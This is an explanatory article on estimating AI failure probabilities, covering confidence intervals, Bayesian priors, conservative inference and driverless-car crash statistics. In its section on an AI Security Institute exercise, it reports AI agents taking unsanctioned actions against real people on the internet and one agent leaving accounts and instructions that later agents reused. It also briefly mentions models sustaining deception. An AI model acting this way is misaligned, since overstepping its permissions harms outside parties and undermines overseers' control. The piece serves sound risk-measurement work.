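# Estimating the probability of AI risks: measured failure rates and expert judgement

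## Two meanings of the probability of an AI failure

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so assessing the risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means estimating both. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that this definition leaves "probability" open to several readings. Two questions show that these readings can differ widely: how often does a given language model (a program that writes text in reply to a query) give a harmful answer to a given query, and how likely is AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2050?

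Anyone with access to the model can estimate how often it gives harmful answers by repeating the same request many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can draw thousands of refusals and then one harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set 10,000 times to each of five models trained to behave safely. One request asked for help with an email that tricks people out of their banking details. An automatic judge scored every answer for harm. Each answer is a trial, an occasion on which the system could fail, and a model's 10,000 answers to one request are the exposure. The share of those answers that are harmful estimates the model's failure probability for that request.

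Nobody can do the same for a global catastrophe, but estimates of its probability circulate widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts give AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. These estimates concern different events, since the Institute's survey defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Harford is sceptical and describes giving such estimates as making up a number.

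The experts did not reach their 2% estimate by counting catastrophes. Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that nobody can establish the relative frequency of human extinction, because it has never happened.

### Frequency and degree of belief

A frequency probability is the proportion of cases in some class in which an event occurs. The simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls finite frequentism, counts only cases that have actually taken place. This gives odd results for short runs. If someone tosses a coin once, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, however fair the coin. Other frequentists therefore define the probability as the proportion that would emerge if the trials continued forever. Ten thousand answers from a language model are a workable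 approximation of that endless series. The years up to 2050 will happen only once, so there is no frequency of catastrophe in them beforehand, and afterwards it will be 0 or 1.

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined it as the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% would therefore regard £2 as a fair price for a bet that pays £100 if catastrophe happens. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect, so the usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

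### Coherence without accuracy

Subjective probabilities have to be consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives a 2% probability to an AI catastrophe through deliberate misuse and 3% to one through loss of control, and the two are mutually exclusive, she should give 5% to a catastrophe by either route. If she gives 4% instead, an opponent can use bets that each pay £100 to guarantee that she loses money. The opponent buys a bet on "either" from her for £4, and sells her a bet on misuse for £2 and one on loss of control for £3. She has then received £4 and spent £5. If no catastrophe happens, none of the bets pay out and she loses £1. If one happens, she collects £100 from the bet on that route but owes £100 on "either", so she still loses £1.

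Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose probabilities break the rules is open to one. The converse theorem is that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities obey the rules, and such a person is called coherent.

Coherence is easy to achieve, though. The forecaster can fix her numbers by raising "either" to 5%, or by changing them to 40%, 50% and 90%. Both fixes protect her from certain loss, and the bets give her no reason to prefer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares coherence with consistency among ordinary beliefs: a coherent believer can be wildly wrong, just as a consistent story can be false. Coherence doesn't supply a counterpart to truth, something in the world that would distinguish good probabilities from bad ones. For recurring events, frequencies can supply one, because we can check whether the things a forecaster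 called 10% likely happened about one time in ten. No such record exists for a catastrophe by 2050.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the hidden sides are fixed and the player does not know what is on them. Based on the visible sides, the player might estimate the chance of a star as 1/3. But the hidden sides could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the real chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6.

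Rolling the die enough times, or looking at its other sides, would remove the ignorance about it. Lohn argues that ignorance accounts for far more of the uncertainty than randomness does for existential risks from AI, which have no history of repeated events. Evidence may suggest, for example, that models keep up a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. That figure describes randomness, but experts still don't know when a model would engage in deception or how society would respond.

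Some writers think the division matters less than it seems. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that all uncertainty is personal, including uncertainty about dice, and that one form of probability covers both kinds. The argument relies on a result of de Finetti's. If all a person knows about a program is that it outputs 1 with chance *f*, and she regards its runs as interchangeable, then her degree of belief that the next run outputs 1 must equal *f*. The two meanings of probability therefore usually give about the same number for a well-tested chatbot. A tester who has seen 20 harmful answers in 10,000, and knows nothing else relevant, will be about 0.2% confident that the next one is harmful.

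An assessor who knows little can give a range instead of a single probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, where another might say 40%. The range describes what the evaluator believes, given what she knows, rather than how the frequency of inaccurate information varied from test to test.

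### Bayes' rule

Orthodox subjectivists add one requirement to coherence, a rule for changing one's mind. When a person learns some evidence E, her probability for a hypothesis H should move to the value that Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after seeing it. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 10% likely that a new model has a hidden flaw. Her test raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and for 5% of sound ones. If the alarm goes off, her posterior is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A colleague who started at 1% would have a posterior of 14% after the same alarm.

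The evaluator and her colleague will soon agree if they can keep testing. Three alarms in a row, from independent tests of the same quality, would raise her probability to 99.8% and her colleague's to 97.6%. This is why the choice of prior matters little in most scientific work. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn that evidence about human extinction is too sparse to have this effect, so priors carry disproportionate weight. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) still recommends Bayesian methods for AI because long-run frequencies are often inapplicable to rare events, but it concedes that the choice of prior can be subjective.

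### Two kinds of interval

Frequentists and Bayesians both put intervals around their estimates, and the intervals can look identical. If a model fails in 2 of 100 independent runs, the Wilson formula, a standard frequentist method, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 7% for the failure probability. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. This does not imply that the interval from 0.6% to 7% has a 95% chance of containing the true value, though people often read it that way.

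A Bayesian can make that stronger statement, but she must first choose a prior. She might choose a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally credible. Updating it on two failures and 98 successes gives a Beta(3, 99) distribution, where each number is the count plus one. The middle 95% of that distribution also runs from roughly 0.6% to 7%. This is a credible interval, and she may say that the true value lies inside it with 95% probability, given her prior. The two intervals agree because 100 runs are enough to outweigh a uniform prior. With no runs, the frequentist formula has no data to use, while the Bayesian still has the interval from her prior, 2.5% to 97.5%.

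The difference between the schools matters in practice when a failure has never occurred. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist may give such an event probability 0, whereas a Bayesian's prior keeps the probability above 0. They worry that a company could exploit this by collecting little data, observing no harm and reporting no risk. The worry applies when the company reports only the observed frequency. If a regulator also asks for the upper end of a confidence interval, a small test will produce a high number, which removes most of the incentive to keep the test small.

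### Choosing the event and the reference class

The probability of an AI failure can mean the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm, or the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. The first is usually low, but the second is much higher because the risk accumulates over users and over time. Angell and colleagues consider a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, and if the answers are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. A model can therefore pass a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

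Using a frequency to estimate the probability of a single case also requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases considered similar enough to it. The standard example is the chance that a man who is a non-smoker and a philosophy professor will live to 80. The proportion who reach that age differs between men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, so the frequencies alone do not determine his chance.

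The StrongREJECT results show the same thing for AI. A company about to release a small, safety-trained model might want to know what share of the 313 requests will draw at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Even if every result is counted correctly, the answer depends on which tested models the company takes as its reference class. If it takes all five, the answer is about 56%, the average of their results. If it decides that only Olmo-3-7B resembles its own model, the answer is 17.9%, and if only Llama-3.2-1B does, 99.5%.

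The difficulty remains when the company tests its own model. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so results for one wording are a poor guide to how the model will respond to users. The company can collect more wordings until its tests resemble real use, but for AI catastrophe, people disagree about which past events belong in the reference class.

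### From measurable to unobservable

Most estimates mix counting with judgement, so we can place risks on a scale from measurable to unobservable. Measurable risks are those whose failures people can count over enough relevant trials before they need the estimate. Unobservable risks involve events that have not happened and that nobody can test in time.

A chatbot's error rate can mostly be measured, because trials are easy to run in large numbers (the StrongREJECT experiment produced more than three million answers per model) and errors appear within days. Measuring it still takes some judgement, because a person or a program has to decide which answers count as errors.

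The probability of a fatal crash by a driverless car is a little harder to measure. Such a crash is a definite event, and every mile driven is a trial. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a new fleet has to cover a very long distance before its crash count gives a useful estimate, and a regulator may have to decide on a licence well before then. The probability becomes easier to measure as the fleet drives more miles.

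An AI-assisted cyberattack belongs near the middle, and its exact place depends on its size. Lohn observes that cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, even if attackers' motives and new methods of attack remain hard to foresee. Very large attacks are too rare to yield such statistics. A panel of 272 experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21%, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The 21% is for weapons and cyberattacks together. Using records of smaller intrusions to inform such an estimate requires an assumption about how the frequency of attacks falls as their size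 grows.

Permanent loss of human control over AI has no observable failure rate, because it has not happened and an experiment that produced it would itself be the catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably grave and permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said far too little is known to estimate it.

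## Counting failures: when frequencies are enough

If a model fails in 2 of 100 runs, the natural estimate of its failure probability is 2%, but a true probability of 1% or 5% could easily produce the same count. The binomial model shows how far the true probability could lie from the observed share.

The model assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on any other. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then:

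P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n trials fail. Two failures in 100 trials have a probability of 18% if p is 1%, 8% if p is 5%, and less than 0.2% if p is 10%. The count is therefore consistent with a p of 1% or 5% but makes 10% hard to believe.

A 95% confidence interval applies the same reasoning systematically. For two failures in 100 trials, it runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. If p were at the upper end, the chance of two or fewer failures would be only 2.5%, and if p were at the lower end, the chance of two or more would be 2.5%. (The Wilson formula, a quicker approximation, puts the lower end at 0.6%.) Running a hundred times as many trials makes the interval only about a tenth as wide. For example, 200 failures in 10,000 trials give an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%.

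### When no trial fails

If no trial fails, the lower end of the interval is zero and the tester only needs an upper bound. She looks for the failure probability at which a clean test would have just a 5% chance. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n, and she has to solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

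| Upper bound wanted (95%) | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million |

Lowering the upper bound on a failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can claim an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries would fail about three million times. The true number might be zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to rule out three million. A billion queries is realistic, since people send language models billions of queries every day, as Angell and colleagues point out.

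These calculations are reliable only if the failure is well defined and detectable, the trials are independent and reflect the conditions of use, the system stays the same, and there are enough trials to measure failure rates as low as the one that matters.

Safety tests of language models often use too few trials. By the same equation with n = 1, one harmless answer to a request rules out only failure probabilities above 95% for that request. When Angell and colleagues took a single answer to each of their 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. (The single answers used the model's most probable word at every step, so they were not quite random draws.) Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples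 per request.

### Defining and detecting a failure

The judge in that experiment, a language model, scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 might have produced higher failure rates from the same answers. The choice of 0.75 is acceptable, but anyone quoting the failure rate needs to include the cut-off.

Judges also make mistakes, and for rare failures even a small error rate can swamp the result. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, and a judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The share it flags is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.09%, which is eleven times the true rate. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

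true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

But she has to know them very precisely. If she thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, her corrected estimate will be 0.2%, twice the true rate.

Having people read every flagged answer removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. If a judge catches 60% of harmful answers and flags none of 1,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of *detectable* failures, so the bound on all failures is 0.3% ÷ 0.6, or 0.5%.

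The record does not always show whether a system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor in a driverless car that can either allow a planned manoeuvre or step in and brake. If it brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Finding out requires simulating what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave such labelling errors out of their calculations, but they find that when logs record a failure without recording whether it was a needless intervention or a missed danger, they can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

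### Testing under the conditions of use

A failure rate depends on both the system and the inputs it receives. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of medical conversations and 0.01% of others. If half the test conversations are medical, the test will show a failure rate of about 1%. If only 5% of real conversations are medical, the rate in real use will be about 0.11%. The test would instead underestimate the rate if medical conversations were more common in real use than in the test.

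A tester who knows the real mix of inputs can reweight the results to match it. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, by Miller, Morell and colleagues, gives formulas for revising the estimate from a failure-free test when assumptions about the inputs change. But reweighting only works for kinds of input that the test included. It also fails against attackers, who look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure and change them when the developer responds.

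Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised this problem for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They noted that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* similarly expresses doubt that observing an AI system in the laboratory can give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere.

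### Independent trials

Test sets often contain groups of similar items. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and words each one ten ways, making 1,000 items. If all ten versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 100 trials, and seeing no failures gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate rather than 0.3%.

The versions usually agree only some of the time. Survey statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 items are equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1.6%.

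Trials run in sequence can also depend on each other, because a program that has just failed may still be in a bad state when the next input arrives. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao handle this by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a failure follows a failure. For tests with no failures, their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), derives bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence, so she doesn't have to assume it.

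### A system that stays the same

Developers usually fix a system after they see it fail, so the earlier trials apply only to the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires anyone making a reliability claim to test the same version of the software that the claim is about.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be, so the old failure rate is not even an upper limit on the new one. They see only one way to gain confidence in the fix, which is to run the new version for a long time without failure.

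Reliability growth models are meant to get around this by extrapolating from the whole history of failures and fixes. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

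### Ten runs out of 122

A recent incident shows how these conditions apply to a real count. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm.

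Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the exact binomial interval runs from about 4% to 15%. The 8.2% accurately describes what happened in the exercise, but whether it applies to anything else depends on how AISI ran it.

The figure pools seven models that behaved very differently. Nine of the ten runs with incidents used Anthropic's Mythos 5. That model was used in 43 runs, so its own rate was 21%, with an interval of 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an incident in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 7% on their average rate. The overall rate would probably have been higher if AISI had used Mythos 5 in half of the runs instead of about a third.

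The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions for reusing those accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If a rare event set off a chain of related ones, even the lower end of the interval could overestimate how often a fresh run would go wrong.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the rate does not apply to the models the public uses. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the task within the rules. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour, though it also occurred in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

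The 8.2% figure also reflects a selection effect and is probably too high as an estimate for AISI's cyber tests in general. AISI examined these 122 runs because its security team had noticed unusual network traffic, and it would not have published a count for an exercise in which nothing happened. The institute is now auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour, which should give a better estimate of the general rate.

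### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be so reliable that testers could never run enough trials to confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes about 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

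Testing many copies of a system at once makes failures appear sooner, but not soon enough to measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

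Butler and Finelli also checked whether growth models could reduce the testing time needed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of debugging. They extrapolated that trend and found that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

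Engineers often make hardware reliable by installing spares. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the system take a majority vote. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10^12 executions. Under that assumption, testers can measure each version's failure rate and multiply to estimate how often two will fail together.

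The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and the evidence is against this. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and far more versions failed together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason: some inputs are hard, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. Testing also could not settle whether very reliable versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10^5 hours and fail together once in 10^7 hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that they are independent, which would imply a joint failure only about once in 10^10 hours.

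These arguments matter less for a chatbot than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli show that the difficulty depends on how quickly testers can work through the inputs. For a system that receives ten inputs a second and is tested at normal speed, they calculate an expected wait of over a million years for a failure. For one that receives an input once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the wait is 16 days. Chatbot queries are quick to test in parallel, so testers can measure failure rates as low as one in a million, and some sampling methods need fewer trials. An AI agent that works for hours on each task is much more like the flight computer.

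An aviation software standard quoted by Littlewood and Strigini set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. This pushes designers to add separate safety systems. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also draws on nuclear regulation, and warns that a good average score can hide rare but severe failures.

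### What a clean record implies about the future

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to put the question in Bayesian terms: after a period without failures, how likely is another one? They considered an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, and represented this with a uniform prior. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the system will survive another t hours is:

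t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand, and about a 9% chance of another ten thousand. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, she would already need to have seen a billion.

An observer with a more favourable prior can reach that conclusion sooner, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. They asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after testing it for a thousand. In their least demanding example, she already had to think there was a 46% chance that it would last that long, so the test raised her estimate by only four percentage points.

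### Beta priors

For trials that pass or fail, the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), one of the family of beta distributions written Beta(a, b). Such a prior works as if the assessor had already seen a failures and b successes, and neither has to be a whole number. After k real failures in n trials, her posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and her average estimate of the failure probability is:

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

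*Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, recommends Bayesian methods partly because many modern systems don't fail in testing, which leaves classical statistics with little to go on. A prior lets the assessor bring in simulations or expert opinion. But it also means that her answer can depend on a choice that looks harmless. All three priors below carry the weight of two trials or fewer, against 1,000 real ones:

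| Prior | Estimate after 20 failures in 1,000 | Estimate after 0 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2.10% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.05% | 0.05% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 2.00% | 0.001% |

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are 20 failures, but with none, the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. This is because when k is zero, the top of the fraction is just a, a number the assessor chose. More trials without failures lower all three estimates but barely change the ratio between them.

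### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution, but they might be able to defend a weaker claim, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain level. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that making an assessor choose a full distribution adds assumptions she has no evidence for, and that these assumptions could be dangerous when there are few or no failures. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior consistent with what she can defend and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

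Suppose an assessor wants to claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. From the way its developers built and checked it, she is 80% confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate that her belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 10,000, where the system narrowly misses the claim but has the best chance of getting through the test anyway. If θ is her initial confidence, ε is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1 in 10,000, then after n clean trials her confidence in the claim is at least:

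θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Solving for n shows how many clean trials she needs to reach 95%:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

The rule of three requires about 30,000 trials regardless of the assessor's beliefs. (Its 95% has a different meaning, but Zhao and colleagues compare the two because people use both to make decisions.) Good prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, while an assessor with weak evidence needs more trials than the rule suggests. If the assessor wants to claim a rate *below* 1 in 100,000, her guaranteed confidence is zero however long she tests, because her beliefs don't rule out a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000.

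Earlier versions of the method dealt only with tests that had no failures, since they were mainly used for systems such as nuclear protection software, where any failure is serious. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to driverless cars, which occasionally crash. The extended version requires the assessor to state the lowest failure rate she considers possible. For deaths per mile, they suggest 10^-15 as an example, rather than zero, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

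That floor greatly affects how many trials the assessor needs. If she has 80% confidence, sees a single failure and uses a floor of 10^-15, their theorem implies that she needs about 270,000 trials instead of 17,300. The worst prior now puts her 80% at the floor, where a failure would be almost impossible, so the failure she saw counts heavily against her belief that the system is good. If she can defend a floor of one in a million, about 62,000 trials are enough. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a general pattern in which the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of her prior.

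The method's weak point is the initial confidence. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the share of similar systems that turned out to be safe, and checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* agrees that fairly high initial confidence could make the required amount of road testing feasible. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of such evidence. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). An assessor who wants to start at 90% on that basis therefore needs eight earlier systems that were built in the same way, are similar to the new one, and are known to have met the target.

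## Driverless cars: a risk that became measurable

By 2015, Google's 55 driverless test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too little driving to show whether the cars injured or killed people less often than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much would be enough and concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Ten years later, one company has driven far enough to measure its cars' rate of injury crashes, but not their rate of fatal ones.

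### How many miles would be enough

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock first asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial, which leads to the same equation as any other test with no failures:

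n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

They also asked how far the cars would have to drive before their death rate could be estimated to within 20%. The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, where x is the number of deaths. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Finally, they asked how far a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving that it was safer at all.

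| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove that cars 20% safer than humans are safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

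The distance needed for proof depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to prove that their death rate was lower. For cars that were 80% safer, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, which would still take the imagined fleet of 100 cars 26 years to drive.

Real fleets are now larger than Kalra and Paddock assumed. Waymo, which began as Google's project, runs nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo (2026) reports that they drive more than 4 million miles a week, over nine times what the assumed fleet would drive.

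### Waymo's crash record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with no human driver. Three months later, the total was 271.3 million. Waymo compares the crashes in those miles with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crash outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
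|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson formula, which is for events per mile, as the binomial is for failures per trial. They treat the human crash rate as known. Waymo argues that ignoring the uncertainty in the human rate makes little difference, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so their rate is much less uncertain than Waymo's.

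The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that counts every crash each of its own cars is in has to compare its rate with the second figure. In 2022 there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles nationally, so comparing a driverless fleet with the lower rate would make it look much worse than it is.

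### Checks by other researchers

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers, but its own researchers wrote them, and the mileage figures come only from Waymo. Outsiders can check the crashes more easily, because federal rules require companies to report them and the regulator publishes the reports.

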